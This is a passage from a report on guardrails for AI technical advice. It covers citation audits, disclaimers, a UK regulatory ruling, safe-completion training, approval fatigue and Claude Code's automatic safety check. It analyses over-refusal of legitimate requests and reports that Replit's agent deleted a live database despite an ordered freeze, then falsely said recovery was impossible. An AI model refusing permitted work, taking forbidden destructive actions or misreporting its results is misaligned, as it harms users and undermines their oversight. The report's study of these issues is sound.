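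Agnoli and colleagues also found that overviews with better support weren't more accurate. The correlation between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01 overall, though it was weakly positive for shorter questions. Overviews with no links scored about the same as those with links (40.4% and 39.2%). One possible reason is that Google's system writes the answer first and looks for matching pages afterwards. Another is that the model relies mainly on its training. The audit doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

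A simpler reason is that citation support measures only what an answer includes. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost. In the disk example, an answer could have a perfect link for every sentence and still not mention that older versions delete named volumes.

Overviews also lacked sources more often for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), although the difference was smaller among short questions.

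None of these audits checked links attached to commands or code. The nearest evidence is the Technology category in the audit by Xu and colleagues. After the researchers removed weather searches that Google had filed there, 89.4% of claims in the category had support. The category had only 86 overviews, all from trending searches. About a fifth of the pages those overviews cited were on social media, forums or video sites, compared with 14% across all categories.

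### Where the links appear and who opens them

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) compares how nine assistants displayed their sources in July 2025. All nine put links inside the text, and most added a panel, a list or a preview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the different layout that Google Search used for AI Overviews in April 2025.

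| Product | Main placement of links | Average links per answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Within the text | 4.0 to 9.5 |
| Claude | Within the text, with sources also shown before the answer | 3.5 to 10 |
| Gemini | Within the text and in a side panel | – |
| Perplexity | Within the text | 16.4 |
| Google Search | On a computer, up to three sources beside the overview, with a button for the rest; on a phone, sometimes none until the reader taps "Show more" | 7.7 to 12.1 |

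These layouts may have changed since, and Google announced a further redesign of Search in May 2026. The averages come from Ouyang and Narechania, Amani and colleagues, Agnoli and colleagues, and *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), and each study used different questions. The wide ranges suggest the number of links depends heavily on what people ask.

More links don't necessarily make an answer easier to check. If each link takes 30 seconds to open and read, 16 links take eight minutes. In the earlier example, the right command saves the administrator only 20 minutes. A single link to the paragraph about `--volumes` would be more useful.

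Few people open the sources cited in AI answers. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview. The researchers probably missed some clicks, because they checked only the first three links and collected the overviews in April, after the searches. Even if they missed half, the figure would be only about 2%.

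People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when an overview appeared, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. They stopped browsing altogether in 26% of visits with an overview and 16% without. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for query type and each person's habits. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen that gives better evidence of cause and effect. In that experiment, overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and users were no more satisfied.

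Many searches don't need checking, so a click rate of 1% doesn't mean that an administrator would ignore the link beside a deletion command. Most people in the Stack Overflow poll used technical documentation alongside AI. The small study by Ouyang and Narechania is more worrying, because they asked 12 students to judge whether assistants' answers were accurate, and the students still rarely opened the sources. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 12% for clicking on references and 22% for hovering over them. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some assistants with poorer sources.

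### Whether sources change what people do

Links can affect people who never open them. Agnoli and colleagues cite research by Ding and others that found people trust answers more when the answers include citations. If readers treat a link as a sign that somebody has checked the answer, a link to the wrong page may be worse than no link.

A 2025 experiment by Kim and other researchers, presented at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, had more encouraging results. According to the summary in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), explanations made people rely more on an assistant whether it was right or wrong, but sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on right ones. Product teams want this effect, and few of the other signals of doubt have produced it.

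The benefit may be smaller in everyday use, because people seem to check more in experiments, as they did in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. Warren and colleagues' test of source icons can't show whether this is true, because nobody could open the icons.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested whether more detailed evidence would help experts. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two AI-written texts about papers on Mars missions and could question an assistant about the papers. For one text, they had ordinary source links that opened the relevant passage. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which divides the assistant's answers and the papers into separate claims and matches them. It marks unsupported claims in the answer and claims in the papers that the answer left out.

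| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI's draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the finished work (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

People trusted the model significantly less when they used PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of the model's text. They also found PaperTrail significantly harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface during a task meant to take about 20 minutes left people with little energy for rewriting. A researcher may doubt a paragraph and still leave it alone because fixing it would mean reading four papers.

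The result is weaker evidence of overreliance than it appears, because the study measured reliance by counting how many words people changed. Keeping a correct sentence counted the same as keeping a wrong one, and someone could have fixed the only serious error by changing a single word. With 26 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had excluded another 12 participants, some for rushing and others because the system was too slow.

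Still, the experiment suggests that a product should make evidence easy to act on as well as easy to see. If no page supports the claim that a command is safe for the database server, the assistant could mark that claim and offer a command that lists the server's volumes. The administrator would then have a quick way to resolve the doubt, which the NASA researchers lacked.

### Readers, publishers and the UK ruling

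Clear links benefit both readers and publishers. A reader wants to check a claim and may need only one sentence from the source, while a publisher usually wants the reader to visit because visits bring in advertising money or subscriptions. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, considered both interests in a June 2026 ruling on Google. *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Google had agreed to clearer attribution, but according to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the regulator imposed the duty over Google's objections. The CMA could impose it because in October 2025 it had given Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal label for companies with substantial and entrenched market power.

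The CMA's ruling requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in its AI search features, and to give users a clear way to reach it. Google had argued that it already had good reason to do this, and that the rule could make Search worse and reduce clicks. It also objected to a draft that referred to sources making a "significant contribution" to an answer, saying it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA dropped that phrase, partly because it is technically difficult to identify which sources contributed to an answer.

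Many publishers had asked for more, such as a requirement for "prominent" attribution. The CMA chose not to prescribe a design, and the final duty allows Google to consider the user's experience, the look of the page and the variety of sources. In its press release, the CMA gave Google nine months to make all the changes, which means until early March 2027.

The ruling also lets publishers keep their content out of Google's AI features without leaving ordinary search results. Maxwell reports that Google planned to test the opt-out setting with a small group of UK websites before offering it worldwide. Opting out protects a publisher's traffic, but if the publisher with the best explanation of a command does so, an overview may cite a weaker page or leave the claim without a link.

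Readers and publishers also benefit from different designs. Bloomberg's highlighted passages help readers find the supporting words quickly. If an assistant showed the passage inside the answer, checking would be quicker still, but the publisher would lose the visit. A low click rate therefore always hurts a publisher that depends on advertising, but it harms readers only when they needed to check the answer and had no other way to do it. Technical documentation is probably a partial exception. A company like Docker publishes it to help people use its software, so it loses less from a missed visit than a newspaper does.

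The ruling gives publishers better information than it gives readers. Google must give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI search features, but it doesn't have to publish how often its AI answers are accurate. The CMA removed a reference to accuracy figures, reasoning that publishing them could put Google at a disadvantage if its competitors published nothing comparable. Google must still explain the steps it takes to ensure and measure accuracy.

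## Standing disclaimers and referrals to a professional

A standing disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", is the easiest guardrail to build and the least informative, because it is the same under every answer. Links change with the answer, so they can at least point an administrator to a relevant page.

### What a fixed notice can do

If an assistant gets 20% of its commands wrong, a hedged command has about a 36% chance of being wrong, based on the hedging rates in *Wrong with Confidence*. A standing disclaimer appears under every command, so a command with a disclaimer still has a 20% chance of being wrong.

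In the disk example, the administrator might first ask what is using the space. The assistant suggests `docker system df`, which only displays disk use. When the administrator then asks how to free the space, the assistant suggests `docker system prune -a --volumes -f`. The same disclaimer appears under both commands, even though the second may delete the customer database.

An administrator who took the line literally would check every command, which can waste more time than ignoring the line. In the earlier invented figures, 20% of deletion commands are wrong, each wrong one loses 240 minutes, and a two-minute check catches 90% of the errors. Checking a deletion command therefore prevents an average loss of 43 minutes (0.2 × 0.9 × 240), while checking a command that only displays information prevents almost none. If one command in 50 deletes something, checking all 50 takes 100 minutes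 and prevents an average loss of 43. The best policy is to check only the deletion commands, but the notice doesn't help the administrator identify them.

A fixed notice can still be useful to a new user who assumes that a computer's answers are always right. But "can make mistakes" is equally true of an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time and one that is wrong 40% of the time, so it gives users little idea of how much to check. A fixed instruction, such as "Check what a command deletes before you run it", would be more useful.

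A standing disclaimer also benefits the company, which can later show that it warned its users. This may or may not reduce its legal liability.

### Whether people notice

In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small warning icon did not reduce trust in false answers. People may not have seen it, or they may have seen it and not cared. A larger icon might solve the first problem but not the second.

Little research has examined whether users of AI assistants stop noticing a disclaimer after many repetitions. Psychologists call this weakening response to a repeated signal habituation, and it seems likely when the same line appears under hundreds of harmless answers. A study could test this by extending the experiment that Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) report in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*. They gave participants medical problems known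 to draw harmful advice from assistants such as Siri and Alexa, randomly added a message not to act before talking to a physician, and asked what the participants would do. A version lasting several weeks could compare how people respond to the first warning and the hundredth.

### The decline in medical disclaimers

Models can also write disclaimers into their answers, for example "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice". Unlike a disclaimer in the interface, these can appear in only some answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often they appeared.

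The researchers compiled 500 medical questions based on what people search for online, with 100 in each of five categories: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek each question three times. They then searched the answers for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice.

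| Year of the model | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The fall is large, but the smoothness of the trend depends heavily on two models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If the 2024 average counts each model equally, as the 2023 and 2025 averages do, the other eight models that year averaged about 1.3%, so most of them had nearly stopped using such disclaimers a year before the trend ends.

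The headline figure also combines very different rates for different kinds of question. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Medication questions are the closest to technical advice in this report's sense, and the answers to them had almost no disclaimers to begin with. Across all the models, the rate for medication was 2.5%, the lowest of the five categories.

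Sharma and colleagues also submitted 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions). They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their figures for individual models don't support the 2025 number. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave very few, but Gemini 2.0 Flash included them for 68.8% of the chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images. Weighting the four models equally gives an average of about 10%, which is still a clear fall from 2023 but a much smaller one than reported.

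Models included disclaimers significantly more often for high-risk images than for low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo included them for 34% of all mammograms in 2023, but for 52% of those in the most suspicious category. The disclaimers therefore gave some indication of how serious the case might be, which is different from indicating whether the answer was right. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten fictional cases of acute eye symptoms, found almost no linear correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers contained a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

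### "I'm not a doctor" and "see a doctor"

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a physician as a disclaimer, because it doesn't state the model's own limits. This choice matters a lot, since a model can easily stop writing "I'm not a doctor" and still tell users to see one. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) used a broader definition and found some form of disclaimer or referral in 99% of answers. The two studies used different questions and models, so the definition doesn't explain the whole gap between 1% and 99%.

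For someone with chest pain, the second sentence is much more useful because it tells them what to do. A referral can also vary with the danger, from "mention this at your next appointment" to "call an ambulance now", which a fixed notice can't do. In the 2026 study, recent models made more explicit and urgent referrals in urgent cases.

Other studies from 2026 suggest that this protection is uneven. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* put 30 questions about low back pain to ten models and found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert included them in at least 84% of their text answers and in none of their image answers. Each model got only five image questions, so the exact rates are rough, but chance is unlikely to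 explain a fall to zero in three leading products.

*Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that whether a chatbot gave a medical disclaimer or declined to recommend a remedy depended on the product and the date. The pattern suggested that changes to the products affected these responses more than the user's medical complaint did. If so, two people with the same symptoms could get different warnings because one asked a week later.

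Sharma and colleagues regard the decline as a loss of protection. They argue that users may mistake fluent answers for advice that a clinician has approved, and they recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the severity of the case. These two recommendations are in tension. Adapting the disclaimer to severity is useful largely because some answers get a stronger version than others, but a disclaimer that appears in every answer soon becomes a standing one.

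The decline could also reflect companies removing text that users ignored. Models that read the images more accurately included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Companies may have deliberately dropped the disclaimers as models improved, or the correlation may be a coincidence, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways. Sharma and colleagues note that the companies don't disclose the design changes responsible. The researchers also used the programming interface, which omits any notices that a company's own app may add.

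Neither interpretation has direct support, because the study counted sentences and did not measure what people did after reading them. Leaving out "I'm not a doctor" probably matters little if the answer still refers people to a doctor at the right moment, but a missing referral in an emergency would matter a great deal. An audit that tracked urgent referrals separately would therefore be more useful than another count of disclaimers.

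Referrals work poorly in server administration, because the person asking is often the professional. Telling the only database administrator on duty to "consult a qualified database administrator" doesn't help them. An assistant can serve the same purpose by saying "Back up the volumes before you run this", because a backup limits the damage if the answer is wrong.

### Where products put their notices

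A disclaimer can only work if people see it. Some products show one beside every conversation, while others put their most specific warning where few people will look.

| Product or page | Notice | Where it appears | Clicks to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in 2025 | A short line that the assistant can make mistakes | At the bottom of the chat window | None |
| Copilot, November 2026 | Reminders that Copilot can make mistakes and that AI is not human | In the interface, repeated regularly | – |
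| Google AI Overviews on health, February 2026 | "For medical advice or a diagnosis, consult a professional. AI responses may include mistakes." | Below the full overview, in smaller, lighter type | One, then scrolling to the end |
| Google's help page on AI Overviews, June 2026 | "AI Overviews can and will make mistakes" | On a separate page | The reader has to leave the results |

The Copilot entry comes from Microsoft's *Transparency Note for Microsoft Copilot* (2026), which describes the reminders as a way to reduce overreliance but doesn't give their exact wording or position. The help page is Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Its "can and will" is blunter than the "may" that searchers see. The page also gives advice, such as checking important information in more than one place and asking the question in several ways. An administrator could use that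 advice but would have to look for it.

Google's placement of its health notice became a public issue in early 2026. In January, the Guardian reported that AI Overviews gave misleading answers to medical searches, including one about the normal range for liver blood tests. Google then removed the overviews for some of these searches, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026). But in a reply quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google disputed the findings, saying that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that, as far as it could tell, the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice.

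A second Guardian article, which the Irish Examiner republished as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that people who searched for health information saw a disclaimer only if they clicked "Show more" and went to the end of the longer text. Google didn't deny this, but said the overviews often mention seeking medical attention within the summary "when appropriate".

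Google's reply has some merit, because advice to see a doctor within the first few lines is likely to do more good than a general notice below them. But giving that advice "when appropriate" depends on the system detecting the danger, and a system that misreads a blood test may also miss that the patient should see a doctor. The statement included no figure for how often the summaries contain a referral.

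The critics' remedy is also uncertain. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the disclaimer at the top, in type as large as the rest. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human–computer interaction at MIT, said that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust". The icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment did not disrupt trust, but it was small, and a full sentence above the answer might do better. Sharma, who also spoke to the newspaper, argued more convincingly that a summary that looks complete gives people little reason to click "Show more", where the disclaimer might be.

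The marketing site DesignRush reported that Google has since begun to expand some overviews automatically, without the "Show more" button. Robby Stein, a Google executive, confirmed in August 2026 that this happens for topics where Google's systems determine it is most useful. The expansion stops if the reader has already started to scroll. If the health notice is still at the end, readers of an expanded overview no longer have to click to reach it, but they still have to scroll.

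Even the label that identifies text as AI-written can be missing. *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 20 October 2026 that some overviews on desktop computers lacked the "AI Overview" label, although the phone version had it. The examples were about films and television shows, where an error does little harm. Schwartz suspected a bug and had asked Google about it. Google had blamed a bug in an earlier case, when AI-written page descriptions also lacked a label on desktop computers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Confirms Testing AI Generated Snippets But Missing AI Label A Bug*.

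People who have learned from standing disclaimers to double-check AI answers can't apply that habit when an answer has no AI label and looks like an ordinary search result.

### What the terms of service add

The strongest warnings are usually in the terms of service, which users accept when they sign up and seldom see when they ask a question. These terms can also describe a much more limited product than the one people actually use.

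In October 2025, OpenAI banned using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Read literally, this could cover someone who asked ChatGPT about their own prescription, but ChatGPT kept answering such questions. The law firm Baker Donelson told its clients that the tools would work as before and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* described such clauses as a way for AI companies to shift the burden to users.

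OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, now apply the licence rule only to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others. They also forbid anyone to suggest that the AI holds professional credentials. The licence rule covers a company that sells a dosing assistant but no longer covers a patient who asks about a dose. This divides responsibility better, because the company can hire a pharmacist to review the product and the patient usually can't.

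Neither version covers the disk command, because deleting a database doesn't require a licence. The rule depends on which work the law restricts to licensed professionals, and that is only a rough guide to how much damage an answer can do. It might or might not cover advice on wiring a switch, depending on where the customer lives. A separate clause is more relevant to the administrator's problem. It bans automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine and critical infrastructure, so it could apply to an agent that deletes a hospital's data by itself.

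Microsoft's wording was harder to reconcile with its product. The *Copilot Terms of Use* (2025), effective 24 October 2025, stated that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", told users not to rely on it for important advice, and made them solely responsible for any actions it took at their request. Yet the company's transparency note of November 2026 presents Copilot as a tool that helps people "move from idea to finished work". Its Cowork feature can send email and manage files, with the user's approval for sensitive actions.

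ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* reported that, after social media users mocked the entertainment line in Copilot's terms in 2026, Microsoft called it "legacy language" from Copilot's early days in Bing and promised to change it in the next update. Versions of the terms dating back to 2023 had contained a similar phrase. Microsoft's summary of changes (2026) to its general Services Agreement, effective 30 September, mentions a renamed Copilot section but not the entertainment line. Because the line was in the separate Copilot terms, the summary doesn't show whether Microsoft has removed it.

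The "entertainment" line is a poor warning even for someone who reads it. Anyone using Copilot for work already knows it isn't just entertainment, and may reasonably conclude that the rest of the paragraph isn't serious either. Elsewhere, the same terms contain sound advice that is easy to follow: users should check Copilot's information before they make decisions or act.

Other companies warn users more directly. According to ITPro, Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "may not always be accurate", while OpenAI and xAI tell users not to treat output as their only source of facts or as professional advice. xAI's terms also mention errors that could cause "corruption or loss of data", which is the risk the administrator faces. That warning would be far more useful next to the `--volumes` option.

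## Refusals, partial answers and confirmation steps

Guardrails that respond to a particular request differ in how much they interrupt the user. From least to most disruptive, they are a warning beside a risky step, a clarifying question that delays the answer, a partial answer that leaves something out, a confirmation step that holds up an action, and a refusal to answer. How much a guardrail interrupts the user is a poor guide to how much harm it prevents.

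### Warnings beside the risky step

The model can write a warning as part of its answer, or ordinary software can scan the answer for a list of risky commands and attach a fixed warning to each. The software reliably catches whatever is on its list, but it attaches the same warning to `--volumes` on a test machine and on the database server. If most of those warnings are irrelevant, users will probably learn to skip them.

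A warning is harder to skip if it contains facts about the user's own machine. "This will delete the volume `customers`, which a database used until yesterday" is harder to skip than "This may delete data", which is true of many commands. To write the more specific warning, the assistant has to look at the server first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, already does something similar for its own safety check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check looks at the state of a project before it allows or blocks a command that could discard unsaved work. Claude Code could show the user the same facts.

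A competent user can read a specific warning in a few seconds and still decide what to do. The warning prevents harm only if the user reads it and didn't already know the consequence. Warnings therefore suit someone who copies one command by hand better than someone who lets an agent run hundreds.

### Clarifying questions

An assistant that doesn't know the administrator's Docker version can ask, and the administrator can answer in one short message. But *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found in a controlled experiment that questions can make people less careful with the answer that follows.

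In one study, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each person worked through three scenarios with fixed requirements, and two of the three responses broke one requirement. Half of the participants got each response immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the response then followed those preferences.

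| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All five differences were statistically significant. People who answered questions also missed more faults in the parts of the response that the questions had covered. In the smart lock scenario, for example, the assistant could ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited this choice but missed the one-week deadline. People accepted 60% of responses with a fault in a part they had answered a question about, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that when people see their own answer reflected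 in the response, they feel the assistant has dealt with that part of the task.

Because the researchers fixed the number of faults, the questions could make responses more personal but not more correct. In technical advice, the main purpose of a question is to prevent an error, and the results allow a rough estimate of how many errors it has to prevent. If questions reduce the assistant's error rate from *e* to *f*, users accept fewer wrong answers when

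0.52 × *f* < 0.39 × *e*,

so *f* has to be below 75% of *e*. An assistant that is wrong 20% of the time would have to get below 15%. Asking for the Docker version could easily achieve that, while asking whether the administrator prefers a short answer would not. The estimate is rough because nobody in the experiment had to live with their choices, and a person about to delete a database may read more carefully.

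At the end, the researchers pointed out the faults and asked participants whether they had noticed them. When participants said they had noticed the specific fault, they had kept the faulty part 24% of the time. When they had only suspected that something was wrong, they had kept it 90% of the time, compared with 92% when they had noticed nothing. People may misremember what they noticed, but the gap is a good reason for assistants to name the exact risk. After asking its question, an assistant could add, "I've allowed for your Docker version, but I haven't checked which volumes you need."

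### Partial answers and safe completions

An assistant can also give part of an answer and withhold the part that could do harm. In August 2025, OpenAI published a training method for this, called safe completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI's earlier models learned to answer in full if a request looked harmless and to refuse if it looked harmful.

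This approach works badly for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The paper's example is a question about the electrical circuit for setting off fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model gave a full specification when the question was worded one way and refused outright when it was worded another way, although both versions requested the same information. A licensed display operator could therefore get either response, depending on the phrasing.

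Safe-completion training judges the answer as well. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. In the next stage, other models score each response from 0 to 1 for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, and the reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Some invented scores for a dual-use question show why this favours partial answers.

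| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General guidance and where to find official data | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

For a harmless question, a full answer can score 1 on both measures, so the model loses reward by withholding information. When researchers asked GPT-5 the fireworks question, the model, which OpenAI trained this way, withheld the figures. It referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft questions for the supplier. A licensed operator loses some time but knows where to look for the figures.

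OpenAI tested the method by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Human reviewers then judged responses to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour.

| | Small model, refusal training | Small model, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
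| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were also less severe than o3's. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Comparing o3 with GPT-5 Thinking gives only weak evidence for safe-completion training, because the models differ in many other ways. The comparison between the small models is fairer, and it showed a modest gain in safety. In OpenAI's automatic grading, however, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

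In the automatic grading of the small models, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but only slightly for harmless and dual-use ones. A flat refusal scores 1 on that scale, and one that offers safety education or alternatives scores 2 or 3. Much of the improvement therefore came from more informative refusals, which do little to help a competent person with a legitimate question. The study didn't test whether anyone could finish a task with the partial answer they received.

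*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

Safe completions deal with answers that break a safety policy, and the disk command doesn't break one. A model trained this way could still recommend `--volumes` with complete confidence. When a command is doubtful, the assistant has to base its partial answer on an estimate of its own reliability.

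### Confirmation steps and approval fatigue

An assistant that runs commands itself can ask the user first. Until August 2026, Claude Code could by default read files without asking, but it showed the user most edits and commands and waited for approval before carrying them out. A user who read a dangerous command at this step could stop it from running.

Anthropic's figures suggest that few people do. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic reported 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them.

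In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is approval fatigue. After dozens of harmless prompts, users have learned that pressing Approve is nearly always right and that reading first only slows them down. The testers had nothing to lose because they weren't working on their own code, so developers with a real database probably catch more. Low stakes don't explain the decline within sessions, since they were equally low throughout. However, testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

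One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. A sandbox uses the operating system to confine the agent to certain folders and approved internet addresses, where it can run commands without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. A session with 60 prompts would then have about 10. Users' catch rate might return to the early-session level of 17%, which is still poor. The sandbox protects people mainly by preventing the agent from reaching files outside it.

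Another remedy is to ask users to approve something worth reading, such as a plan for a whole task. When Claude Code presents such a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. This suggests that people read the plans, but not that 39% of them are dangerous, since users may reject a plan because they want a different design.

Anthropic chose a third remedy, letting software do most of the approving. On 14 August 2026, "auto mode" became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its other apps. A separate check reviews actions that could do damage and blocks the risky ones, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

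Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the testers were shown. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having a person also review every command would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells this product and benefits when people leave it running. Its evidence from real use is also less convincing than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

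Other companies set different limits on their agents. OpenAI's Codex has one mode in which an automatic review handles permissions and another that gives the agent full access. Replit now keeps its agent, which builds and runs apps, away from live data by default, according to SaaStr, a community for software businesses.

### Refusals and over-refusal

A refusal prevents any harm the assistant's answer could cause, but a user with a legitimate question gets no answer. Over-refusal means declining or only partly answering a request that was safe to answer in full. For example, an administrator who asks how to kill a process that won't stop should get a command, even though "kill" can also refer to violence.

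Researchers measure over-refusal by collecting harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful requests, and counting how many the assistant refuses or only partly answers. The rate depends heavily on which requests they choose. A model might refuse 10% of requests written to look alarming but almost none of the questions it gets on an ordinary working day, so rates from different tests aren't comparable.

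Outright refusals are easy to count, but identifying diluted answers takes more judgement. Yuan and colleagues used a four-point scale that can register both, where 1 covers a flat refusal and 4 means a full answer. However, the average score can hide incomplete answers. If a model fully answers eight of ten harmless requests and refuses two, its average is 3.4. If it instead gives those two requests partial answers worth 3 points each, the average rises to 3.8, but neither request has received a complete answer.

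For an agent, the equivalent of over-refusal is blocking a harmless action. Anthropic published test results for an earlier version of auto mode, in which a quick check looks at each action and a slower one re-examines any that the first flags. The tests used 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees and 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
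|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then the slower one | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If a false alarm wastes one minute and a missed dangerous action wastes 240, the quick check alone is better when more than about one action in 300 is dangerous. In routine coding, dangerous actions are probably rarer than that, so the slower check makes sense. For an agent with access to a customer database, a company might reasonably prefer the quick check alone because it is stricter. Anthropic tested only 52 dangerous actions, so the 17% figure could easily be several points too high or too low.

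If each of 100 harmless actions in a long session has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 33%. After a false alarm, the agent can try another way, so the user may lose only a moment, but a person who asks a question and gets a refusal has to rephrase it or go elsewhere.

### What would have prevented three deletions

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, the community he founded, with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. By SaaStr's count, he had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told him that restoring an earlier version was impossible, but he tried it and recovered the data.

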